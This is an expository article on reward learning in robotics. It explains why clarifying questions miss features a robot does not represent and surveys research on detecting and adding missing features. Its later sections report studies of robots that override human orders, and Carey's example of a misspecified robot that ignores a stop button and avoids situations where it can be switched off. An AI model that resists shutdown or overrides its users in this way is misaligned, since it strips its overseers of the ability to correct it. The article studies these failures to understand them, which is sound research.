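# Why clarifying questions miss features the questioner does not represent

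## How a system chooses what to ask, and why a missing feature never comes up

Reward learning is a part of machine learning and robotics in which a system infers what a person wants from their demonstrations, corrections, or answers to questions. Engineers use it because people want different things from the same machine and can rarely express what they want as a formula. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. Users differ on how far the robot should stay from obstacles and how quickly it should move, so it asks each user.

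People will answer only a limited number of questions, so a good deal of research concerns which one to ask next. A common method is to pick the question whose answer should reduce the system's uncertainty the most. This works well when the system can represent what the person actually wants. If she cares about a feature the system does not represent, the method assigns no value to questions about it, and the system can become certain of a wrong conclusion about what she wants.

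### Features, weights and beliefs

A feature is an aspect of a situation that can matter to what a person wants, such as how far a robot arm stays from a laptop or how high it carries a cup above a table. The system turns each feature into a number and gives it a weight, which stands for how much the feature matters and in which direction. The reward of a path is then a weighted sum:

R(path) = w₁ × (distance to laptop) + w₂ × (height above table) + …

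A positive w₁ means the person wants the arm away from the laptop, a negative w₁ means she wants the arm close, and zero means she does not care. The designers usually fix the features beforehand, and the system learns only the weights.

It starts with a belief, meaning a probability for every setting of the weights that it considers possible. Together these settings form its hypothesis space, the set of answers to "what does this person want?" that the system can represent. To ask a question, the robot shows two paths and the person picks the one she prefers. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the settings that predicted her choice and lowers the probability of the rest. People make mistakes, so the choice counts as evidence and not as proof. Bıyık and colleagues use a standard model in which the person picks path A over path B with probability

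P(A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

A large difference in reward makes her choice almost certain, and equal rewards make it a coin flip.

### The information-gain rule

Write w for the unknown weights and q for the answer to some question that the robot might ask. The value of that question, before anyone has answered it, is

I(w; q) = H(w) − E[H(w | q)].

H(w) is the entropy of the current belief, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the system is sure, 1 when two settings are equally likely, and 2 when four are. H(w | q) is the entropy that would remain after a particular answer. The answer isn't known yet, so E averages over the possible answers, weighted by their probability under the system's current belief. The information gain, I(w; q), is the resulting expected fall in uncertainty. The system computes it for many candidate questions and asks the one with the highest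 score.

Bıyık and colleagues point out that information gain can also be written as H(q) − E[H(q | w)]. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the second is the person's own uncertainty when she answers. The best question is therefore one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person finds easy to give. Under an older criterion, volume removal, the robot tries only to rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It may then ask whether the person would rather it moved at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone can tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives its top score to a question that shows the same path twice. Information gain correctly gives that question the lowest possible score. But a robot that lacks a feature treats paths that differ only in that feature as the same path, so it gives questions comparing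 them the lowest score too.

The rule is still in use. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), for example, robot arms use it to choose questions about a list of candidate features they receive in advance.

### A robot that carries coffee

In one of the scenes Merker and colleagues use to test their method, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Suppose, in a simplified version, that the robot represents two features, distance to the laptop and height above the table, and that its designers did not think of distance to the person. The robot starts with four equally likely hypotheses, so its uncertainty is 2 bits: the user wants the cup far from the laptop and high, far and low, near and high, or near and low. Few people want coffee near a laptop, but the robot has not learned that yet. Assume for now that the user never makes a mistake.

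The robot considers asking the user to choose between two paths at the same height, one close to the laptop and one far from it. Two of its four hypotheses predict that the user will choose the close path, and two predict the far one. Either answer rules out two hypotheses and reduces the robot's uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, so the question is worth 1 bit. A question about height alone is worth 1 bit for the same reason. If the user chose the wrong path by mistake one time in ten, each question would still be worth about 0.53 bits.

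Suppose two paths have the same laptop distance and the same height, but one brushes past the person's shoulder and the other stays well away from her. All four hypotheses assign the two paths equal reward, so each predicts that the user is equally likely to choose either one. Whatever the user answers, Bayes' rule multiplies all four probabilities by one half, and normalizing them restores their original values. The uncertainty stays at 2 bits, so the question provides 0 bits of information, even though the user may feel strongly about it and answer at once.

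This result does not depend on the numbers in the example. The choice formula depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B), which includes only represented features. When two paths agree on all of those features, the difference is zero for every setting of the weights, so the answer gives no evidence for one setting over another. A question purely about a missing feature therefore has zero information gain, the lowest possible value and the same as for the question that shows one path twice. Merker and colleagues note a similar case in their own system, where the robot can tell the user to attend only to certain features. A question whose two paths agree on those features then "produces no information at all".

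The robot asks its two good questions, and the user picks the path far from the laptop, then the low one. One hypothesis is left, so the entropy is 0 and no further question can give the robot information. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and prove that a robot using the rule should stop asking exactly when even its best question is worth less than its penalty. Here, that happens after two answers. The robot is right about the laptop and the table, but it may still carry hot coffee past someone's ear. Its belief would be the same if the user really did not mind where the cup goes relative to the person.

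### When the answer goes to the wrong feature

The example so far has made the robot's task easier by keeping the distance to the person constant in the laptop question. Real paths differ in several ways at once, and a robot cannot hold constant a feature it does not represent. Its laptop question could easily compare a path that is near the laptop but far from the person with one that is far from the laptop but near the person.

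Suppose the user mildly wants the cup away from the laptop (a weight of 1) and strongly wants it away from the person (a weight of 3), and count each distance as 1 for far and 0 for near. The first path scores 3 and the second scores 1, so she picks the first. Under the robot's hypotheses, she would make this choice only if she liked coffee near the laptop. The robot therefore discards both hypotheses that had her laptop preference right and counts one bit of uncertainty as resolved. The probability it assigns to her true preference about the laptop falls from one half to zero, so on this point it would have done better not to ask.

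Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured this kind of misattribution in a simulation of a robot feeding a person with a spoon. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from answers to pairwise comparisons. The answers came from a fixed "true" reward based partly on food in the mouth and food on the floor. When the network had access to every feature behind the answers, a robot that optimised the learned reward succeeded in 97.3% of trials. When they hid the food from the network, success fell to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The network had put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, which it could still observe, and had also given weight to a joint angle and two components of the arm's motion that did not affect the true reward.

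Tien and colleagues also trained a robot on the true reward while keeping the food out of its observations, and it succeeded in 99.0% of trials. The failure therefore came from the learned reward, not from the robot's inability to observe food. The weighted sum does not explain the failure either, since a neural network is far more flexible and still failed when the relevant input was absent. However, the comparisons came as a ready-made batch, so the experiment tested learning from answers, not choosing questions.

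Letting the system choose its own questions probably makes the problem worse. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, observe that a system which selects its own data uses its model both to select the data and to interpret them. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no hypothesis in its space is true, the error enters at both steps. The coffee robot, for example, relies on its model when it mistakes the confounded laptop question for a clean one, and again when it interprets the answer.

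### Why more questions do not help

Further questions sometimes correct a misattribution. If the next few laptop questions happened to keep the person at a constant distance, the user's answers would move the laptop weight back towards its true value. But the robot cannot arrange for that to happen, and in many rooms it will not.

Suppose the robot assumes one answer in ten is a mistake, puts no penalty on asking questions, and asks twenty of them about the laptop in a kitchen where the person usually sits on the opposite side. In fourteen, the path that avoids the laptop comes close to the person, and the user picks the other path. In six, the two paths are equally far from the person, and she picks the one that avoids the laptop. Each answer shifts the odds between "she likes paths near the laptop" and "she likes paths far from it" by a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1). The answers for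 "near" outnumber those for "far" by eight, so the robot ends up favouring "near" by nine to the eighth power, or about 43 million to one, although "near" is false. Twenty more questions with the same split would square that number.

The general result is sixty years old. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to a Bayesian belief as data accumulate under a wrong model. Under certain conditions the belief ends up inside a set that he called the asymptotic carrier. If the model is correct, that set holds one point, the true value; if not, it may hold several, and the truth is not among them. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, gives a plain modern statement of the theorem: the belief concentrates on the parameters that best fit the data. "Best" here means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence,

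D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)),

where P(y) is how often outcome y really occurs and Q(y) is how often the hypothesis predicts it. The divergence is zero only when the two match exactly.

In the kitchen, the user picks the path near the laptop 70% of the time. The hypothesis that she likes it near predicts 90%, which gives a divergence of about 0.22 bits per question. The hypothesis that she likes it far predicts 10%, which gives a divergence of about 1.49 bits. Both are wrong, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other, and the difference of 1.27 bits adds up with every answer. After twenty questions it comes to a little over 25 bits, which is again odds of 43 million to one. More data narrow the belief around the closest wrong hypothesis without bringing it nearer to the true one. A very large hypothesis space does not prevent this by its size alone. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional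 Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves the same kind of concentration for models with infinitely many dimensions, so long as the truth lies outside them.

The closest wrong hypothesis can work fairly well for a while. In this kitchen, "keep near the laptop" agrees with the user's choices 70% of the time, because keeping near the laptop usually means keeping away from the person. But when the person leaves, the robot still stays near the laptop, even though it no longer has a reason to.

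The belief does not always settle, and Berk gives an example in which it never converges. Something similar would happen in the kitchen if the two layouts came up equally often and at random. The odds would drift, and the robot would spend most of its time nearly certain of one hypothesis or the other, switching between them. Berk's theorem also assumes a fixed source of data, but a system that picks its own questions keeps changing the source. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends the result to learners whose actions affect what they observe. Their belief concentrates near whatever fits best given the mix of actions so far, and the best fit can change as the mix changes. Jin recounts a 1991 finding by Nyarko that such a learner may cycle forever, because the data from each action can make a different action look best. In all these cases, the belief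 still cannot reach a hypothesis outside the space, because Bayes' rule multiplies existing probabilities and a hypothesis that the system does not contain has no probability to multiply.

Tang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by analysing prediction error. They split a model's error on new cases into three terms. The first is the gap between the truth and the best predictor in the model class, the second is the gap between that predictor and the one the system learned, and the third depends on whether the two gaps are in the same direction. Only the last two depend on the data. The usual information-gain score ignores how the choice of data interacts with the model's bias, so they add terms to it that favour data typical of later use and data that offset the bias. Their version outperforms the standard one in their experiments. It can reduce the damage from a missing feature, but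 it leaves the first term unchanged.

Six of the twenty answers contradict the robot's favoured hypothesis, where it expected about two. With a one-in-ten slip rate, six or more would turn up only about 1% of the time. This is evidence that something is wrong, but ordinary belief-tracking does not use it. As Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, such methods reason about which hypothesis might be correct, not about whether any of them is. A robot that also estimates how careful its user is can explain the discrepancy by concluding that she slips 30% of the time. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own detection method, which can still mistake a missing feature for slight noise in what the person does.

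If missing features are this harmful, designers might include every feature they can think of. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) offer some support for this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They simulated a robot that receives orders from an imperfect human, infers from them how much weight she gives each feature, and then does what it estimates to be best, even if that means disobeying. When the robot's model included irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than it needed to but still did better than a robot that followed every order. When features were missing, it was overconfident, overrode orders it should have followed, and sometimes did worse than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is far better to err toward extra features than missing ones.

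Tien and colleagues found that, in a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, performance got steadily worse as more irrelevant features stayed in the input. This is probably compatible with the result from Milli and colleagues, who drew their features independently at random, so an extra one had no systematic connection with anything the human wanted. In the reaching task, irrelevant features such as the arm's angular velocity happened to correlate with reward in the training data, and the learned reward came to depend on them. Extra features seem to do little harm when they vary independently of what matters, but a designer often cannot guarantee that independence.

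### Three kinds of gap, and a user who has not thought of it either

"The system never asked about it" can describe quite different faults, and they need different repairs.

Distance to the person might be an underspecified feature, meaning that the robot represents it but the data leave its importance unsettled. Merker and colleagues study this situation. A user who demonstrates how to carry the mug may watch the laptop carefully and pay little attention to how close the mug gets to a person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, models this by giving each feature a number for how much care the user gives it. When the number is low, her demonstrations vary more and give weaker evidence about the feature's weight. The information-gain rule works well in this case. As long as the robot's belief about the weight is wide enough, a question about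 it scores well, and the answer can change that belief.

An unraised feature is one that the system could represent or put into words but does not consider when it chooses a question. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for recommending news articles in which this can happen. The language model GPT-4 lists ten features of articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and a separate Bayesian component uses expected information gain to choose questions about those ten. If a reader cares about a feature that GPT-4 left off the list, a question about it has no value in that component's calculation, as with the coffee robot. Yet GPT-4 could very likely have named the feature if prompted.

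A system has no variable, measurement or phrase for a missing feature, so it cannot produce a question about that feature by reweighting what it already has. Someone has to supply a new representation, or the system has to build one. If neither happens, a designer can still reserve some probability for "something else".

Users often do not know what they care about, although the discussion so far assumes that they do and need only the right question. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students who had recently chosen a business school to imagine that they had not yet chosen, and to list every objective relevant to the decision. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives and ticked those that mattered to them. In the 62 usable responses, students listed 7.4 objectives on average but ticked 13.6. Of those ticked, 6.0 matched objectives they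 had already listed and 7.6 were ones they had not.

The students' rankings suggest that the objectives they added from the checklist mattered to them. On average, 4.0 of a student's ten most important objectives were ones she had recognised on the list but had not produced herself. Seventy-one per cent of the students had overlooked at least one of their top five, and 10% had overlooked the most important one. These gaps are more striking because the students had already been through the decision. In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) conclude that, without help, people facing an important decision may miss up to half of the objectives they later agree are important.

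This limits the obvious remedy, a catch-all question such as "is there something else that matters?" Even a system with a narrow hypothesis space can ask it, because it names no feature. But it relies on the user's recall, and the students' recall was incomplete. A question that names a feature relies on recognition, at which people are much better, as the ticked boxes show. Someone must already have thought of the feature, though, before a question can name it. Bond and colleagues drew up their master list by brainstorming and talking to earlier students, so it could not include an objective that occurred to none of those people. If distance to the person is absent from the robot's features and has not occurred to the user, the user will honestly answer "no" to the catch-all question.

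## Robots corrected about something they do not represent

A person can correct a robot without waiting for it to ask a question. If its arm carries a cup of coffee too close to her, she can push the arm away, and the push is evidence about a feature the robot would never have asked about. But the robot can only interpret the push using the features it has. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a woman pushes the arm away from her body. The robot does not represent distance to her, but the push also changes the cup's height above the table, which it does represent, so it wrongly infers that she wants the cup closer to the table. This is the same misattribution as with the confounded laptop question.

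Bobu and colleagues wanted the robot to detect when none of its hypotheses explains a push, so that it could at least avoid learning something false. In later work, the same detection prompts the robot to start adding the missing feature.

### Estimating whether any hypothesis fits

The method adds a second unknown to the robot's model of the person. Written with rewards in place of the paper's costs, the probability of a push is

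P(push) ∝ exp(β × [R(path after the push) − λ × (size of the push)²]),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The squared term is there because people avoid pushing harder than they need to, and λ sets how much that effort counts. The number β describes how closely the person's behaviour follows the reward. At β = 0 she pushes at random, and at very high β she always picks the best push.

Most methods fix β in advance. Here the robot infers it together with the weights, so it holds a probability for every combination of the two. If some setting of the weights explains her behaviour well, the robot's belief moves towards that setting with a high β, and if none does, it moves towards a low β whatever the weights. In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence.

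Suppose a robot represents only height above the table. It can carry the cup along four paths, at heights 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it does not know whether the user wants the cup low or high. The user guides it along the path at height 1 because that path clears her shoulder. With β fixed at 3 and effort ignored, her choice has a probability of 4.7% under the hypothesis "low" and 0.24% under "high". Both hypotheses favor a different path, but her choice is twenty times as probable under "low", so a robot that started undecided is now 95% sure of "low". Suppose instead that β could be either 3 or 0, with equal probability at the start. At β = 0 each path has a probability of 25%, far more than her choice has under either hypothesis at β = 3. The belief in β = 0 rises to 91%, and the belief in "low" reaches only 54%. If she had chosen height 0, which is highly probable under "low" at β = 3, the belief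 in "low" would have reached 83%.

Bobu and colleagues did this calculation for demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task and the robot can work out the result afterwards. They used 19 settings of the weights, nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and 1,500 sampled paths to stand for everything the person might have done. They suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask for clarification when the most likely β is below a threshold for every setting of the weights. Such a robot would have a reason to ask other than information gain, but it could not identify what to ask about.

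The full calculation is too slow for a push in the middle of a task. The 2018 method therefore estimates β first, by comparing the push with the smallest one that would have changed the represented features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2 × [(size of actual push)² − (size of smallest push)²]).

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. Suppose the user wants the cup lower. If she presses almost straight down, her push is only slightly larger than the smallest push that would lower the cup as far. With squared sizes of 10 for her push and 9 for the smallest, β̂ is 3.5. If she pushes the arm sideways and the cup dips a little, a much smaller push would have lowered it as far. With squared sizes of 10 and 1, β̂ is about 0.39.

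The robot then converts β̂ into a probability p that the push concerned a feature it represents, and updates its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × p × (features of pushed path − features of planned path).

The constant α sets the size of the step, and the full formula also adjusts p for the size and direction of the feature change. The ordinary method is the special case where p is always 1. When p is close to 0, the robot keeps its old weights.

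### What happened with real pushes

To fit p, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup, with one push per run. They told each person whether to correct the cup's height above the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. They then recomputed β̂ with features added to or removed from the robot's set. It was significantly higher when the set contained the feature the person had been correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes about a missing feature still changed the represented features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things the person did not mean to teach it.

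Twelve people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds, then took part in a user study. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In each pair, the robot represented the relevant feature in only one task. Participants saw the faulty motion and the desired one, then corrected the robot by hand, once while it used the ordinary method and once while it used the method that estimates β.

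When the robot lacked the feature, its motion was significantly closer to the desired one with the new method (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did equally well, so the added caution had no measurable downside. In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, for example less need to undo their own corrections. They did not rate it higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, since learning less from a push about the cup's angle does not teach the robot about angles.

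### When a known feature happens to fit

The method depends on the push or demonstration looking strange under every hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues tested this in their 2020 paper with 12 people, who guided the arm past a laptop from a cupboard shelf to a spot just above a table. The robot represented three features: motion efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop.

When people were asked to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot did not represent, it had low confidence in everything. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence further. So far the method worked as intended.

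When the body-avoiding task was repeated with the person in a different starting position, some people took a route that kept the cup away from both their body and the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence from one of these demonstrations that the person cared about the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took the shortest route that avoided their body, and the robot's confidence was low for those demonstrations, as it should be. Its confidence stayed low when all 12 demonstrations were combined, though the laptop hypothesis became somewhat more likely.

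Both groups received the same instruction, and only the route differed. A missing feature is therefore easy to detect when it varies independently of the known features, but hard to detect otherwise. A robot that relies on β alone cannot distinguish the second case from success. Bobu and colleagues expect richer hypothesis spaces to make the problem worse, because some hypothesis can nearly always account for a single demonstration. They propose gathering more input, and making it more varied. However, the robot cannot arrange the right variety itself, because it has no variable for the person.

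A robot that represented both features would not settle such a case immediately either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a robot that has two candidate goals and sees the person take an action that is optimal under both. Even if she never makes mistakes, the probability the robot assigns to the true goal stays below 1. But a robot that considers both goals remains unsure and can ask, whereas in the laptop case the true explanation was not among the candidates.

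Confidence can also fall when the robot is not missing a feature. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot did represent, as the total distance over the path. The mathematically best path drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the arm gradually. The robot's formula rated this as a poor attempt, and one demonstration did not clearly identify any weights, although all 12 together indicated the right ones. A low β may therefore mean that the robot lacks a feature or that people do not move as its formula assumes, and the method cannot distinguish the two.

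### Showing the robot the feature

A robot that detects a gap still lacks the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the person supply it. When a correction produces a β below a threshold, the robot asks her for feature traces. To give one, she moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. For the laptop, she starts with the arm above it and moves the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance. The request works like a catch-all question that she answers by moving the arm. Bobu and colleagues assume that, having just corrected the robot, she knows which aspect she meant, and this avoids some of the trouble the business students had with recall.

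The robot trains a small neural network to turn its raw state, meaning the positions of its joints and nearby objects, into a number between 0 and 1 for the new feature. It trains the network on pairs of states from the same trace, in which the feature must be stronger in the earlier state than in the later one. A trace of average length has 39 states, which make 741 pairs. The robot scores each pair with the formula it uses for a choice between two paths, but with the network's output in place of the reward. This allows for errors from an unsteady hand. Further pairs train the network to give all traces about the same starting value and about the same ending value. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, updates the weight using the correction it could not explain, and replans its path.

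Bobu and colleagues tested their method on six features. With ten traces from an expert, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones. The exception was a feature that penalised passing between two objects, where the network learned only the general shape. They then compared the method with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations of the whole task. In three tasks, each with one missing feature, their method came closer to the true reward at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more states than the traces. Each trace isolates one feature, whereas a network learning from demonstrations has to work out both what matters and how much it matters relative to everything else.

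Twelve people new to the method each taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic ruled out work with the real arm. Their features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096), though with only 12 people a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. Rewards built on these features still beat those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical arm.

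All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify and demonstrate what has just annoyed them. Bobu and colleagues note that some features, such as comfort, are hard to demonstrate at all. The method also takes considerable effort, since the person must give about ten traces for each feature. The process starts only when β triggers it, so a robot that has explained a person's push by a correlated feature never asks for a trace.

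The raw state limits what a user can teach the robot. A complete description of the arm and the objects took 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and the network picked up accidental correlations among them. The researchers cut the list to 36 and then trained on positions alone or on orientation alone. An automatic rule for choosing between these two was right about 85% of the time. The network could learn distance to a laptop because the laptop's position was among its inputs. If a user cared about something the inputs did not record, such as how hot the coffee is, no number of traces would teach it to the network.

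*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), by the same four researchers, extends the approach to robots that learn before they start work. The person first teaches each feature separately with traces, then teaches how the features combine. She has no failed correction to prompt her, so she has to work out for herself which features the robot needs.

### Missing, or learned in the wrong place

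A robot may fail to explain a user's push because it learned the relevant feature badly. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that learned to avoid a laptop while the laptop stood in one spot. The feature it learned depends on everything in the scene, and the robot has not learned that only the laptop matters. Someone moves the laptop, the robot passes over it, and the user pushes the arm away. The robot has low confidence that its existing features explain the push, so if it treats every unexplained push as a missing feature, it will ask for traces and learn a second laptop feature. Repeating this lengthens the list of features and increases the risk of spurious correlations.

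Lourenço and colleagues have the robot run a check before it asks the person for data. The robot shifts its planned path and the corrected path by the distance the laptop moved, back to where the laptop stood during training. It then uses the shifted paths to recompute β̂ for each feature. If a feature now explains the push, that feature belongs to the laptop, and the robot moves the feature with it. If no feature does, the robot treats one as missing and asks for the data.

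They show this in a simulation with a laptop and a vase. Near the laptop's new position, both learned features were zero along the planned and corrected paths, so neither could explain the push. After the shift, the laptop feature was 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The robot could then correctly attribute the push to the laptop feature, which the push had reduced.

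The example shows that the calculation can work, but not how often it would. It involved only two objects, and there was no user study. The method assumes that people correct one feature at a time, and someone has to tune the threshold between small and large β̂ beforehand. In the basic version, the robot also has information about which objects have moved. Within those limits, the check saves the person from teaching the same thing twice, and the robot asks for traces only when it probably lacks a feature.

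### Letting a language model propose the feature

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use the language model GPT-4o instead of a person to teach the robot missing features. Their method, ALGAE, starts from a few demonstrations and an incomplete list of features. The robot finds the weights that best fit the demonstrations and uses them to plan its own best path. If that path differs from the demonstrated one, a feature may be missing. The robot then gives GPT-4o both paths, a description of the task, the positions of the objects and the current feature list, and asks for one new feature that explains what the demonstration did better. GPT-4o names the feature and writes code to compute it. The robot adds it to the list, refits the weights and compares the paths again, repeating the process until they are close enough.

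In simulation, Peng and colleagues removed one feature at a time and scored the resulting motion on the true reward, with 1 for the best possible path and 0 for the worst. In the simple grid worlds ALGAE scored 0.99 or more. They also tested an arm carrying a coffee cup, and compared ALGAE with two methods in which the language model sees no pair of paths. In one it proposes every feature at once, and in the other it proposes the weights as well. These are the arm's scores when the relevant object had moved since training:

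| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model proposes features | Model proposes features and weights | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Cup upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

ALGAE has a large advantage for the laptop but none for the person. When the goal of the motion had changed instead, the scores for distance to the person were 0.66 for ALGAE and 0.67 for the model that proposed features and weights. Peng and colleagues write that their method outperforms the others on all features, but their results for this one show a tie. Each figure comes from only three random seeds.

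A real four-legged robot with an arm learned three tasks from three demonstrations each. In one, it had to keep a wet rag away from a textbook. ALGAE beat the method in which the language model proposed features and weights, and by a wider margin than in simulation. In a cluttered room, that method produced features for the robot's position relative to every object in sight. ALGAE uses a pair of contrasting paths, which narrows the features to those that could explain the difference between them.

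The person gives only the demonstrations, which is far less than ten traces per feature, but this reduction comes partly from the set-up. In the simulations, Peng and colleagues decided whether the two paths were close enough by comparing them on the true features, including the one they had removed. This gave the procedure a signal that something was still missing, which a robot in a kitchen would not have. They suggest that a person could make this judgement instead. The prompt for the coffee task also listed positions for only the human and the laptop and asked for a feature computable from the scene, so GPT-4o had few candidates to consider.

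The ALGAE paper acknowledges that the method works only where the language model's guesses match what the person wants. GPT-4o can readily guess that coffee should stay away from a laptop. It would probably have more trouble with a user who dislikes the arm passing on her left because she hears poorly on that side. Feature traces have an advantage here because she supplies the feature herself. Neither method solves the problem of correlation. If the robot's path already matches the demonstration for the wrong reason, the language model has no difference to explain.

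*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related system in which a language model suggests hidden preferences that might explain a change in someone's behaviour, and uses the likeliest one to decide what the robot should represent. When the model's confidence is low, the system can ask the person. The robot can then ask about a feature that was not previously on its list, provided that the language model has suggested it.

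### Orders to a robot that is sure of itself

A robot that cannot explain what a person does can carry on with its task or defer to the person. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot could dismiss a correction it cannot explain and carry on. This keeps it from learning the wrong weights, but if the user is pushing the cup away from her face, carrying on is the wrong response. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that lacked features overrode orders it should have followed. They propose that such a robot should defer to the person.

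People sometimes give mistaken orders, and Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on its best estimate of what the person wants, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The proof requires that the person's true preferences be in the robot's hypothesis space. Otherwise, the robot may refuse even her first order. Suppose that it represents only distance to the laptop and can take a path near the laptop, at a middle distance, or far away. She orders the middle path because it is the only one that avoids her shoulder. A positive weight on distance makes the far path best and a negative weight makes the near path best, so no weight makes the middle path better than both others. A robot that acts on its estimate will take the near or far path even if she has a good reason for her order.

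Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. Their robot uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make the orders so far most probable. They prove that, with a cap on the size of the weights, a robot using this estimate follows a first order whenever some setting of the weights would make that order the best choice. A robot with a complete set of features should therefore follow almost every first order. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed had that been its first order. If it would have disobeyed too often, it probably lacks a feature, so it follows all later orders. In their simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and no worse when they were all present. The test shares a weakness with every other method in this section. If the missing feature happens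 to agree with a known one during those ten orders, the robot passes and starts to overrule people.

This matters most when a person orders a robot to stop. Some researchers had argued that a robot unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because the order to stop is evidence about what they want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this argument can fail when the robot's reward model is wrong. In the paper's example, a small game, the human has a hidden preference θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of games, a programming error flips the sign of the θ term, so the robot computes the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

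The faulty robot is unsure about θ, but it prefers the risky action whether θ is 0 or 1, so no order can change its decision. In half of the games with a faulty robot, θ is 1 and the human loses 50. These losses occur in 5% of all games and lower her average result by 2.5. She can gain 2 at best, so she loses on average whatever she orders. A stop button does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

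Carey's error is a flipped sign, but the paper argues that many other kinds of misspecification could cause similar trouble. A missing feature fits this pattern. The coffee robot's hypotheses may differ about the laptop, but they all imply that brushing past the user's shoulder is harmless. If she tells it to stop, the robot can interpret the order as evidence about the laptop or as a mistake, but not as evidence about her shoulder. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises the same concern about systems that modify themselves. It offers a theoretical argument and illustrative empirical results, but does not claim to have validated the argument on deployed systems. A system that prunes its hypothesis space for performance could lose what it needs to represent consent or harm, and would then treat human corrections about them as noise.

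A robot that passes Milli and colleagues' test is not safe by Carey's standard, because a system that handles only some kinds of misspecification will resist correction when it faces the other kinds. A stop order that bypasses the robot's reasoning works better. In the game, the human first orders the safe action and then orders the robot to stop. A sound robot has already earned 1 before the second order, and a faulty one shuts down before doing damage, so the average is 0.9.

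That works only if the robot cannot avoid the situations in which the button is available. The faulty robot will avoid them if it can. Carey tries rewarding the robot for stopping. A large reward makes the sound robot stop too, which leaves the human with nothing. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise expect works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's expected reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises that reward. Carey does not solve the problem but argues that obedience to a stop order should rest on a weaker assumption than a flawless reward model, for example that one small, verified component works as intended.

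## Robots that ask about neglected features from a given list

A user's push reveals a gap only if she notices that something is wrong. Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu, three researchers at MIT, want the robot to find and ask about gaps in what it has been taught. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May 2026, the robot names a feature that the user seems to have neglected and requests new demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, from October, Merker and colleagues use the same diagnosis to choose questions that ask the user to pick one of two paths.

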